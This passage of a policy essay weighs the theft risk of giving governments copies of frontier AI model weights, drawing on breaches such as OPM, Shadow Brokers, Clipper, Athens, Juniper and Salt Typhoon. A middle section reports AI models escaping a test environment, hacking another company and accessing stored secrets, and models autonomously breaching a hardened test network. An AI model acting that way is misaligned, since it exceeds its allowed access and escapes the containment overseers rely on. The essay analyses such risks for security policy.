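spread over commercial data centres. One more in a government vault looks trivial by comparison. But what matters in the formula is the number of separately secured holders rather than the number of files. A single flaw in the developer's systems might expose all 5,000 copies, and a 5,001st behind the same defences would change very little. A government site brings new administrators, new buildings and new suppliers, any of which might fail when the developer's do not. The addition is smaller if the cloud firm that runs the classified enclave already hosts the model for the public, since some of the people and software are the same.

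The formula also gives the same weight to a theft on the day training ends as to one a year later, when the model may be out of date. If a model's value to a thief halved every six months, a copy that reached the government six months late would be worth half as much, and the agency could limit the loss further by deleting old versions. The delay would matter a lot to a foreign state trying to catch up in AI research, but less to a gang that wants a hacking tool, since an old model can still break into a badly maintained network. But many criminals may not need to steal weights at all. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds attackers are getting by with "cheap, capable open models" and illegally resold accounts.

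### Copies of the copy

So far the government has had a single copy, but if one agency finds it useful, others will probably be interested too. Section 4(f) of the White House memorandum of June 2026 gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until early October to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves". The purpose is reasonable, since agencies with similar tasks shouldn't all have to adapt the same model separately.

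It's unclear what will pass through these exchanges. Agencies might share small models that they built for a particular job, or send questions to one central server, and neither would spread frontier weights. But if the frontier weights themselves go from enclave to enclave, each enclave with its own machines and administrators becomes another holder. Take five of them, each with a 4 percent yearly risk:

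1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18.5%

If government help has cut the developer's risk to 5 percent, the total risk of theft from the developer and the enclaves is about 22.5 percent, more than twice the risk before the government got involved. With five enclaves, giving the government a copy in exchange for help lowers the total risk only if each enclave's yearly risk is below about 1.1 percent.

Under the memorandum, agencies must also write baseline security practices for AI systems by the same deadline. The White House then reviews the practices before they are published, so the exchanges could be open before the rules for protecting them are in force.

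### Two losses from government files

The 4 percent figure is invented, but the government's record of keeping secrets of similar value offers some evidence. Intruders have broken into the systems that telephone companies maintain for official wiretaps, but two other losses came from the government's own files.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal government's employment records, disclosed that hackers had taken the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees and background-check records on 21.5 million people. The background-check records included security clearance applicants' relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The government paid for credit monitoring, but fingerprints can't be replaced. The hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had used a contractor's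 login. The CIA reportedly pulled officers out of the embassy in Beijing afterwards, because Chinese intelligence could identify them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen records.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The most damaging, released in April 2017, was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had kept secret. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than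 $10 billion.

The personnel office was poorly defended, and nobody would choose it to guard model weights. Its breach is mainly a warning about letting copies spread to any agency that asks for one. The NSA, by contrast, is the kind of agency people have in mind when they say the state should guard the weights. The tool it lost was also similar to a frontier model that is good at hacking, since it was a dangerous file that worked just as well for the people who stole it.

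Both breaches are about a decade old, and the government has tightened its security since. Many of the leaked NSA files date from 2013 or earlier, so the reforms that followed Edward Snowden's leaks may have come too late to protect them. No one has publicly established how the files got out. But in 2016 the FBI arrested an NSA contractor who, prosecutors said, had taken home some 50 terabytes of data over two decades. He continued for years after the Snowden reforms. Prosecutors never charged him with the Shadow Brokers leak. His collection was about 25 times the size of the two-terabyte model, which weakens the case that weights are too bulky for an insider to take.

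### Developers' own accidents

The developers' recent record isn't reassuring either. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, a term that normally covers passwords and access keys.

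Like OpenAI's models, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

These incidents differ from the NSA's loss because the intruders were models being tested, not spies looking for weights. There is still no public case of a state stealing a frontier model. But the incidents show that some of the companies building the most capable models couldn't keep them inside a test environment. A government that runs its own copy takes on the same problem. If it runs the copy with the safeguards off, as testers often do, it needs defences against the model as well as against outsiders.

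The government has more security experience than the companies, but also more recorded catastrophes. These records are probably not enough to judge which is more secure, because agencies and companies both keep most of their breaches quiet.

### When attacks become cheap

On December 1, 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built for AI models to attack. The institute's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path, but this one had none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The result probably raises the risk of theft for everyone who holds model weights.

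Without human help, two OpenAI models broke into a test network that a UK institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168.

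On RAND's scale, SL1 covers amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000, so by cost alone, breaking into a hardened company network now falls at the bottom of the scale. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network during the test and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results. But someone who had stolen the weights could remove the safeguards and would then have a cheap tool for stealing more.

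Attackers using AI may still be unable to breach the best-protected targets. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 percent on hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". A disconnected government network also blocks a remote attacker's usual way in.

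The number of holders matters more when attacks are cheap. A spy service with one expert team has to choose its targets and may never reach the second-best one. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, the service can try every holder at once and keep trying. Holders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC, whom Martin quotes, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of which exploited familiar weaknesses. A holder that fixes its systems promptly is therefore much safer than one that takes months to approve a change.

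### One guarded project

Merging developers into a single project changes the risk of theft more than adding a government copy does. Suppose six developers have models of similar quality, each with an independent 10 percent yearly risk of theft, and that stealing any one of the models would be about equally bad. The chance that at least one is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. Even if a single merged project attracted enough attention to double the yearly risk to 20 percent, a theft would still be much less likely than with six separate developers.

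But that compares a guarded project with badly guarded companies. If a strict security standard brought each company's risk down to 2 percent, the total for all six would be about 11 percent, lower than the merged project's 20 percent. If five companies met the standard and the sixth stayed at 10 percent, the total would be nearly 19 percent. The weakest company accounts for about half of that, which is why supporters of a merger doubt that separate projects can ever be safe enough.

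The research organisation Forethought examined this choice, without quantifying it, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper notes that attack surface grows partly with the number of projects, since each has a security system that can fail, and partly with total size, since every employee and building is a possible way in. A merger removes the duplicated systems, but a merged project that became much bigger than the companies combined could have more to defend than they did. It would probably also have more money for security and closer access to the government's best protection.

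A single project would also be a more tempting target. Forethought expects that it might provoke more serious attacks sooner, leaving it less time to build its defences. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them, and new technology could make that security cheaper. Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would have a stronger motive to steal them, and that it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

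Whether a government copy makes theft more likely may depend on who is trying to steal the weights. Forethought argues that better defences would stop many weaker attackers, but that China has the resources to keep trying and more reason than anyone to do so. A merger is therefore more likely to keep weights from criminals and terrorists than from China. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) also list limited proliferation as an advantage of a US national project, but they oppose such a project because they see other dangers in it, including war.

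Forethought says it is not an expert in security, and its case for separate projects depends on a government being willing and able to protect several companies at once. It concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good overall, but bases this on the concentration of power rather than the risk of theft.

### Hardware that keeps the weights in

All these calculations assume that whoever runs a model can also copy it. That is true on ordinary servers, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator with enough control can then read them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of hardware that could let someone run a model without having access to its weights.

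Confidential computing, which is already on sale, lets a developer run its model on someone else's computers without giving the owner a readable copy. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form to a machine whose processor has a protected area that the machine's administrators can't see into. In a step called attestation, the processor produces a signed statement of what hardware it is and what software it is running. If the developer accepts the statement, it releases the key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

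For a government enclave, this would lower the risk of theft from the added copy. If the developer's own risk were 10 percent and the enclave's fell from 4 percent to 0.5 percent, the total would fall from 13.6 percent to about 10.5 percent. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. The developer could also use the hardware in its own data centres, which would reduce the larger of the two risks.

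Major chip makers and cloud companies offer the technology, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working with their cloud partners to run models with it. But Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. There is no common standard for attestation across makers' chips, and most of the work so far protects models in use rather than in training. The protection also depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The technology wasn't built to withstand a sustained attack by a leading state.

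The more ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation inside. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands, only a narrow connection for questions and answers. The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once and has no path to the outside. If someone tried to open the device, it would erase its secrets. The module could be suitable for SL5, but no one has built one. Firms in the field estimate that tamper resistance against leading states will by itself take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production.

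Even a perfect module would leave the model open to distillation, because the model still has to give answers. Someone also has to hold the encryption keys. If the developer holds them, it may be able to refuse to unlock the next version. If the agency holds them, it can decrypt the file before loading it, which gives it a copy the module doesn't protect. The proposed chip would only run the model, so an agency that wanted to train it further on secret data would need the weights somewhere else.

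## What does the history of government access to encryption keys show?

Governments have asked private companies for a way into their products before, and the longest dispute has been over encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Police and intelligence agencies have repeatedly asked for exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data. In one form, key escrow, a third party stores a copy of the key and hands it over when an agency produces a warrant.

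Opponents of key escrow warned that thieves would target the stored keys, and opponents of giving the government a copy of model weights now make a similar argument. The record on encryption mostly supports the warning about keys. It is a less reliable guide to weights, because a government can store them offline but cannot recover them once they are stolen.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls when connected between a telephone and its handset. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), a memoir by a cryptographer who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices.

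The government announced the new chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. To encourage other manufacturers to use it, the government let them export products containing Clipper freely. US law treated encryption as a munition, so companies otherwise needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad.

Every Clipper chip contained a secret cipher called Skipjack, a serial number and a permanent key of its own, the unit key. Two government agencies each stored one share of every unit key. Each share was as long as the key itself. Take a toy key of four bits, 1011. One agency might hold the random number 0110 and the other 1101. Anyone with both can compare them digit by digit, write 1 wherever they differ, and get the key back:

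0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011

Either share alone looks random and gives a thief no information about the key.

When two people made a call, their chips agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for that call. Each chip also sent the other a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field:

32-bit serial number + 80-bit call key, encrypted with the unit key + 16-bit checksum = 128 bits

The chip encrypted the whole block with another key, which all Clipper chips shared. Agents with a warrant would record the call, decrypt the block and read the serial number. They would take that number to the two agencies, combine the agencies' shares into the unit key, and use it to decrypt the call key, which would then decrypt the call.

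### The flaw, and the lack of buyers

The NSA gave Blaze samples of a card with a closely related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to know what stopped people from using the cipher without sending a genuine block. A chip refused to decrypt a call until it had received a valid block from the other side. But the receiving chip didn't know the sender's unit key, so it couldn't tell whether the encrypted call key inside was real. It could test only the checksum, and a 16-bit checksum has just

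2¹⁶ = 65,536

possible values. A user could try random blocks on his own chip until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts. The other phone would accept that block, and agents who had recorded the call would get nonsense out of it.

This let people use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access, which defeated the purpose of the chip. It didn't let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its basic design objective and that using the technology was voluntary.

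Hardly anyone adopted the Clipper chip voluntarily. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, and it charged more than $1,000 for that product while encryption software was becoming almost free. Buyers also had to trust a cipher that outsiders couldn't inspect. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a better checksum. By about 2000, the government had relaxed its export rules and given up on key escrow.

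Encryption hindered the police less than they had expected. In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years it might understand at most 40 percent of what it recorded on wiretaps. Blaze found that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. That count dates from before phones and messaging apps encrypted almost everything by default, so the FBI may have been wrong only about the timing.

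### Why cryptographers expected trouble

After the Clipper affair, eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, set out the general case against key escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They looked at what governments required of all escrow schemes rather than at the details of particular ones. Agencies wanted keys within two hours, at any time, without the user knowing. So somebody had to store extremely valuable keys and keep them accessible at all times.

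Keeping keys secure conflicts with releasing them quickly. The usual way to protect a very valuable secret is to store it offline, divide it among several people and require a slow procedure to use it. A key centre with two hours to answer would have to confirm that the request came from a real officer, in a country with more than 17,000 police organisations. It would also have to check the court order and the target's identity, then deliver the key securely. An impostor would have a good chance of obtaining a key because the checks would be rushed. Dividing the key between agencies helps, but they then have to coordinate quickly, and the whole key still ends up on some machine where a thief could find it.

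Every user of a key centre would also depend on the honesty of its staff. A thief who would never bother with one person's phone might spend a great deal to rob a centre that could unlock millions.

The 1997 report also used Clipper as evidence that encryption, already hard to get right, becomes much harder with the added complexity of government access. It did not blame incompetence at the NSA, which designed Clipper and which the report said might be the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world.

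Most of the group returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), when the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister again called for access. The paper explained that companies were by then moving to forward secrecy, in which a system makes a new key for each conversation and deletes it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Key escrow requires someone to keep the means of reading old messages, and one theft could expose everything ever sent under that escrow key.

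"Keys Under Doormats" argued that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted messages. If American law gave the FBI a key to a messaging app, Britain would want one too, and China had already hinted that it might. A company with customers in all three countries would have no principled way to choose among them. Politics therefore makes it hard to limit access to one government. A later case at Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, showed that it is hard for technical reasons too.

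### Athens

In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software on three telephone exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the exchanges, had included wiretapping code in an upgrade the year before. The code copies a call and sends it to a second line, normally a police line.

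Ericsson also sold a program for managing the taps. It records each authorised tap, so an auditor can compare the list with the taps actually running. Vodafone hadn't bought it. Its exchanges could tap calls, but nobody at the company was using the feature or had the tools to check on it.

The intruders altered 29 of the exchange's roughly 1,760 blocks of code to start taps directly, and changed the commands that would have shown technicians what was running. They sent copies of the calls to mobile phones they had registered for the purpose. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy.

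The taps ran for about seven months. Vodafone noticed a problem only because some text messages failed to arrive, and Ericsson found the software while investigating. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed at once, which probably warned the intruders, and the company later destroyed visitor books and wiped access logs that might have identified them. Greece fined Vodafone €76 million. No recordings have surfaced, so nobody outside the operation knows how much the intruders heard. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer in 2015, but no court has established who was responsible.

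A larger case in Italy involved less sophisticated methods. According to Abelson and colleagues' 2015 report, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists, between 1996 and 2006. They seem to have done it for money.

### Juniper

In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls, which protected the private networks of companies and government agencies. Part of the code took over what many cryptographers believe was a backdoor the NSA had built for itself, allowing an eavesdropper to decrypt traffic.

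Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A US standard that the NSA had promoted included a random number generator called Dual EC. It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and keeps a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of the digits of s × Q and uses s × P to make its next secret number. Working backwards from s × Q to s is infeasible. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked them so that P = d × Q, and kept d. That person can take the output and multiply it by d:

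d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. A computer can easily try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits.

The NSA supplied the Q in the Dual EC standard. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggest that the agency knew the matching d, though nobody has proved that it did. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* cites former employees who said that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC, and that Juniper added it to satisfy a large customer despite some engineers' concerns. Juniper used a different Q from the NSA's and has never publicly explained how it chose that value.

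In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another one. Bloomberg attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper then shipped the altered software to its customers for three years. The cryptographer Matthew Green called this "rekeying" and noted that it took a change of only 32 bytes (comments reposted by Muffett in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*). The intruders could decrypt traffic protected by the altered version without stealing a key, whether or not the NSA could do the same with the earlier version.

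What the hackers read is not publicly known. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) listed telecommunications companies and US military agencies among the customers who may have been exposed. If the military agencies were exposed, a feature the Pentagon had requested left its own traffic open to China.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 US investigators concluded that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone companies. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports at least nine major providers breached, including Verizon and AT&T. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports hundreds of companies breached across the whole campaign.

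In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) adds that they reached the systems that phone companies use to carry out legal wiretaps. A foreign spy service could learn from such a system which of its agents the FBI was watching. Chinese hackers who broke into Google some years earlier had found a database of surveillance targets there.

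Most accounts of how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon got in mention unpatched routers and stolen passwords. Gallagher's sources said the group used SS7, an old system through which phone networks exchange information, for some early scouting but not to gain entry. The intruders seem to have found the wiretap systems, a valuable target, once they were inside. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that they entered through the access built for police, as people often say. The case supports the warning about concentrated targets, but it differs from Athens, where the wiretapping code itself caused the harm.

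The phone companies also had warning, and at least one was able to limit the harm. A June 2022 report for CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, and the agency withheld it from the public for four years. T-Mobile largely escaped harm after its security team spent months looking for suspicious activity, traced it to a system in a data centre in Washington state, and cut the cable.

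The government's own surveillance records have since proved vulnerable too. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that on February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, and later classed the breach as a "major incident". The intruders got in through a third party and exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Officials reportedly suspect China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this.

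### The case for exceptional access

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, took no side in its 2018 report, *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. It proposed eight questions to ask about any access scheme, including how well it would work, what it would cost and how much it would weaken security. The committee also heard from three experienced engineers who thought safer designs were possible, at least for phones already in police hands, like the one the FBI tried to make Apple unlock in 2016.

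Ray Ozzie, a former chief technical officer of Microsoft, proposed a design in which a phone stores its own passcode in encrypted form and only the manufacturer has the key to decrypt it. Police who have the phone and a warrant send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which sends back the decrypted one. Unlocking the phone this way permanently freezes it, so that nobody can use it or alter the evidence. A thief who stole the manufacturer's key would still need to get hold of each phone, which makes mass surveillance impractical. This is an improvement on Clipper, where anyone with the keys could listen from a distance.

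In late 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a way to give the government access without stored keys. A messaging company could quietly add a government participant to a suspect's chat or call, much as the police once clipped wires to a phone line. The encryption would not change, but the company would have to stop its app from telling users who was in the conversation. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of other critics objected that users could then no longer trust what the app told them.

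Supporters of access also argue that some systems of this kind have run for years without known abuse. Ozzie pointed to the keys that companies such as Apple use to sign software updates. A thief could use a stolen key to put malicious software on a vast number of phones, yet the big manufacturers seem to have kept their keys safe. Many companies store copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, and even Abelson and colleagues accepted in 2015 that this works tolerably well within one business or one well-regulated industry. They also described the known failures of police access to phone networks as a "small but troubling number of cases", a modest count for equipment installed worldwide.

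The claim that these systems are safe would be more persuasive if people reliably noticed when they failed. Vodafone found its taps by accident after seven months, and Juniper took three years. Until then, both companies' systems would have been counted among those with no known abuse. Signing keys do get stolen from less careful owners, and the makers of the sabotage program Stuxnet used some that belonged to legitimate companies. A signing key also leaves its vault only occasionally, whereas police would want phones unlocked every day.

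### How far weights resemble keys

A key centre and a government copy of the weights both count as extra places to steal from in the formula for combined risk, but they differ in what a thief gains and in what anyone can do about the theft.

| | Escrowed key | Wiretap system in a phone network | Government copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets | The means to read data he must still obtain | Calls, and the names of people under surveillance | A model he can run once he has enough chips |
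| Must it stay within reach of a network? | Yes, if police want keys within hours | Yes | Only if people are using it |
| What the owner can do after a theft | Change the key, though data already copied stays readable | Close the hole | Nothing about the stolen copy |
| Whose products must change | Every maker of encryption | Every phone company | Nobody's |

The main objection in 1997, that the secret must always be within reach, applies poorly to a copy of the weights that the government keeps in reserve. If the government wants the copy only in case the developer collapses or stops supplying it, nobody needs the weights within two hours. Clipper's best idea, dividing the key between two agencies, probably suits model weights better than it suited telephones. Officials could encrypt the two terabytes, put the drives in a vault, and divide the key in the same way. A thief who took the drives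 and robbed one of the agencies still could not decrypt the weights.

Splitting the key does less to protect a copy that analysts use all day. Someone has to combine the shares and load the decrypted weights onto running machines, and after that the split key protects only the drives in the vault. Venado has no outside connection, but it has users, administrators and a steady flow of files in and out. The more a government uses its copy, the closer it comes to the situation the cryptographers described.

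Comparing weights to keys understates how hard it is to recover from a theft of weights. In 2011 hackers robbed RSA, a security company that kept copies of the secret numbers in its customers' login devices. This is about the closest anyone has come to robbing an escrow centre. RSA offered to replace the devices, and the stolen numbers became useless against customers who accepted. A developer can't do anything similar, because the stolen model still works even if the developer's next model is better.

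Quick detection helps less too. T-Mobile could afford to spend months hunting for intruders. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the two-terabyte model in

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

and cutting the cable the next morning would achieve nothing. A rate of failure that is bearable for keys may therefore be far too high for weights.

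The argument from complexity mostly doesn't apply to model weights. Key escrow would have required redesigning thousands of products and giving up forward secrecy for everyone who used them. Storing a copy of the weights on a drive in a government building doesn't change the product that other customers use. But a government might ask for a permanent connection to the developer's own servers, or for a hidden command that switches off a model's safeguards. Either would create a backdoor in a service that millions of people rely on, and Athens and Juniper would be close precedents.

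The Juniper case also shows a limit of the fingerprint check that a laboratory can run on its copy of a model: the check detects only changes made after delivery. Juniper's intruders altered the software before it left the company, so a customer's fingerprint would have matched for three years. A government that receives weights from a developer has to worry about tampering at the developer as well as in its own building.

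The Salt Typhoon hacks also offer some support for giving the government its own copy of a model's weights. The group learned about court-ordered surveillance by hacking the private companies that carried it out. An intelligence agency that sends questions to a developer's servers takes a similar risk, since the questions reveal what it is investigating. The agency can keep its questions from the developer by running the model itself, but it then has to protect the logs, and the FBI failed to protect its phone numbers.

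## Can nuclear custody serve as a model for AI?

People who want the state to hold frontier weights often point to the atomic bomb. The United States has kept nuclear weapons in state custody for eighty years, with more success than it had with encryption keys. But it succeeded mostly because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Weights involve no such material and are more like the bomb's design, which Soviet spies had before the first bomb exploded.

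### The system of 1946

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of the bomb from the army to a new civilian body, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb in a reasonable time.

The Commission owned the material but did not have to hold all of it. A university could keep some for research but could never own it. The Commission had to take material back from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for an undisclosed purpose, and no applicant could receive enough to build a weapon. The Commission could also hire companies to run its plants if they accepted frequent inspections, followed its security rules and did not subcontract without permission. It could make weapons only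 with the president's express consent, given at least once a year, and only the president could order it to hand them to the armed forces.

The rules on information were stricter still. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing fissile material, unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official having to classify it. The FBI investigated everyone who needed access. Anyone who passed restricted data to another country to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

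### How the system loosened

*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in 1947 the Commission had enough material for 13 bombs, and that preparing an attack with them would have taken weeks. The Commission's side argued that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, also thought the generals were too eager to use them. The Defense Department replied, in *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, that its forces had to be ready to fight and that dividing responsibility for the stockpile between two organisations made this harder.

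The military gradually won custody of nuclear weapons, though no president ever announced a change of policy. In 1950 President Truman sent bomb casings and other non-nuclear parts abroad but kept the fissile cores at home. The next year he gave the military a few complete weapons without consulting the Commission. President Eisenhower then released cores to match the parts already handed over, agreed that the whole stockpile would transfer automatically in an emergency, and by 1959 had given the military full control of every weapon stationed away from the central stores. The military held a few dozen of the country's roughly 1,000 bombs when he took office in 1953, and about 90 percent of 18,000 when he left in 1961. According to a summary of the Commission's own account, attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, any concerted effort to defend civilian control ended in the spring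 of 1956, less than ten years after the Act.

Wellerstein attributes the change partly to the Cold War, which made speed seem more important, and partly to later commissioners who fought less hard. Bomb design also mattered. Some early bombs had a removable core, so civilians could keep the core while the air force kept the rest. Later designs sealed the core inside, so whoever had the bomb also had the core. Wellerstein adds that the designers could have kept the cores removable if anyone had made civilian custody the priority.

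A government copy of a model could also pass from civilian to military control. CAISI, which tests models before release, is part of the civilian Commerce Department. If it receives weights for testing and a military command later comes to depend on the model, the command can argue, as the Pentagon did about nuclear weapons, that it needs custody to be ready.

The entry of private companies also loosened government control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and run reactors under licence, although section 52 kept the fuel in government ownership. A 1964 law ended that monopoly. According to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, the law extended one provision to material "whether owned by the Government or others". The government no longer insisted on owning the material, but it still licensed the owners, inspected them and checked their inventories.

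### What the spies took

Security officers at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb during the war, read letters and listened to phone calls. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that they caught no spies there. At least four people were passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come with a British delegation, handed over the plans for the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied more information about implosion, the method of squeezing the plutonium core with explosives. The fourth was Oscar Seborer, an army technician whose role became public only in 2019, according to *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025).

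Officials on the atomic bomb project wrongly thought they had protected its secrets. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 which concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. A developer or agency that knows of no theft of its model weights today could also have missed one.

OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, doubts that anyone could have kept the spies out. Most of them volunteered because they sympathised with communism, and Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass didn't know about one another. The secrecy itself also drew attention to the work. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American scientists were suddenly publishing much less about fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

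The first Soviet bomb exploded on August 29, 1949, 49 months after the first American test, and its design was virtually identical. OSTI estimates that spying brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs* cites experts who put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years. Flerov, who went on to work on the Soviet bomb, told the interviewer in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that the spies had saved "one or two years at most". He had an obvious reason to play down their help, but his figure is close to the American ones. If spying saved 12 to 24 months, the Soviet Union would have needed 61 to 73 months without it, so it shortened the wait by between a fifth and a third.

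That is a modest saving for a full set of plans. Wellerstein explained to a reader that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is making the fissile material, and that the Soviet Union had to figure out most of that itself. The New York Review of Books, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, describes uranium shipped from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and prisoners mining it in Central Asia. Soviet scientists also repeated the American work because they didn't entirely trust what the spies had sent.

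Nuclear weapons have spread slowly since then. Nine states have them today, and no private group is known to have built one. The scarcity of fissile material probably slowed the spread more than secrecy did, since several countries developed their own designs. But Wellerstein notes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, would have judged secrecy by whether it delayed others and made the bomb more expensive for them, not by whether it kept the bomb from them for ever.

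### Losses that leave no gap

Los Alamos, where o3 now runs, kept losing track of information long after the war. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, cites 57 recent incidents in which the laboratory compromised or may have compromised classified information, and puts 37 of them in the most serious class. In 2000 two hard drives with weapon design information disappeared. They were found behind a copy machine more than a month later, according to a press report quoted in POGO's *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos?*. In 2006 a contractor's employee took classified files home on a thumb drive.

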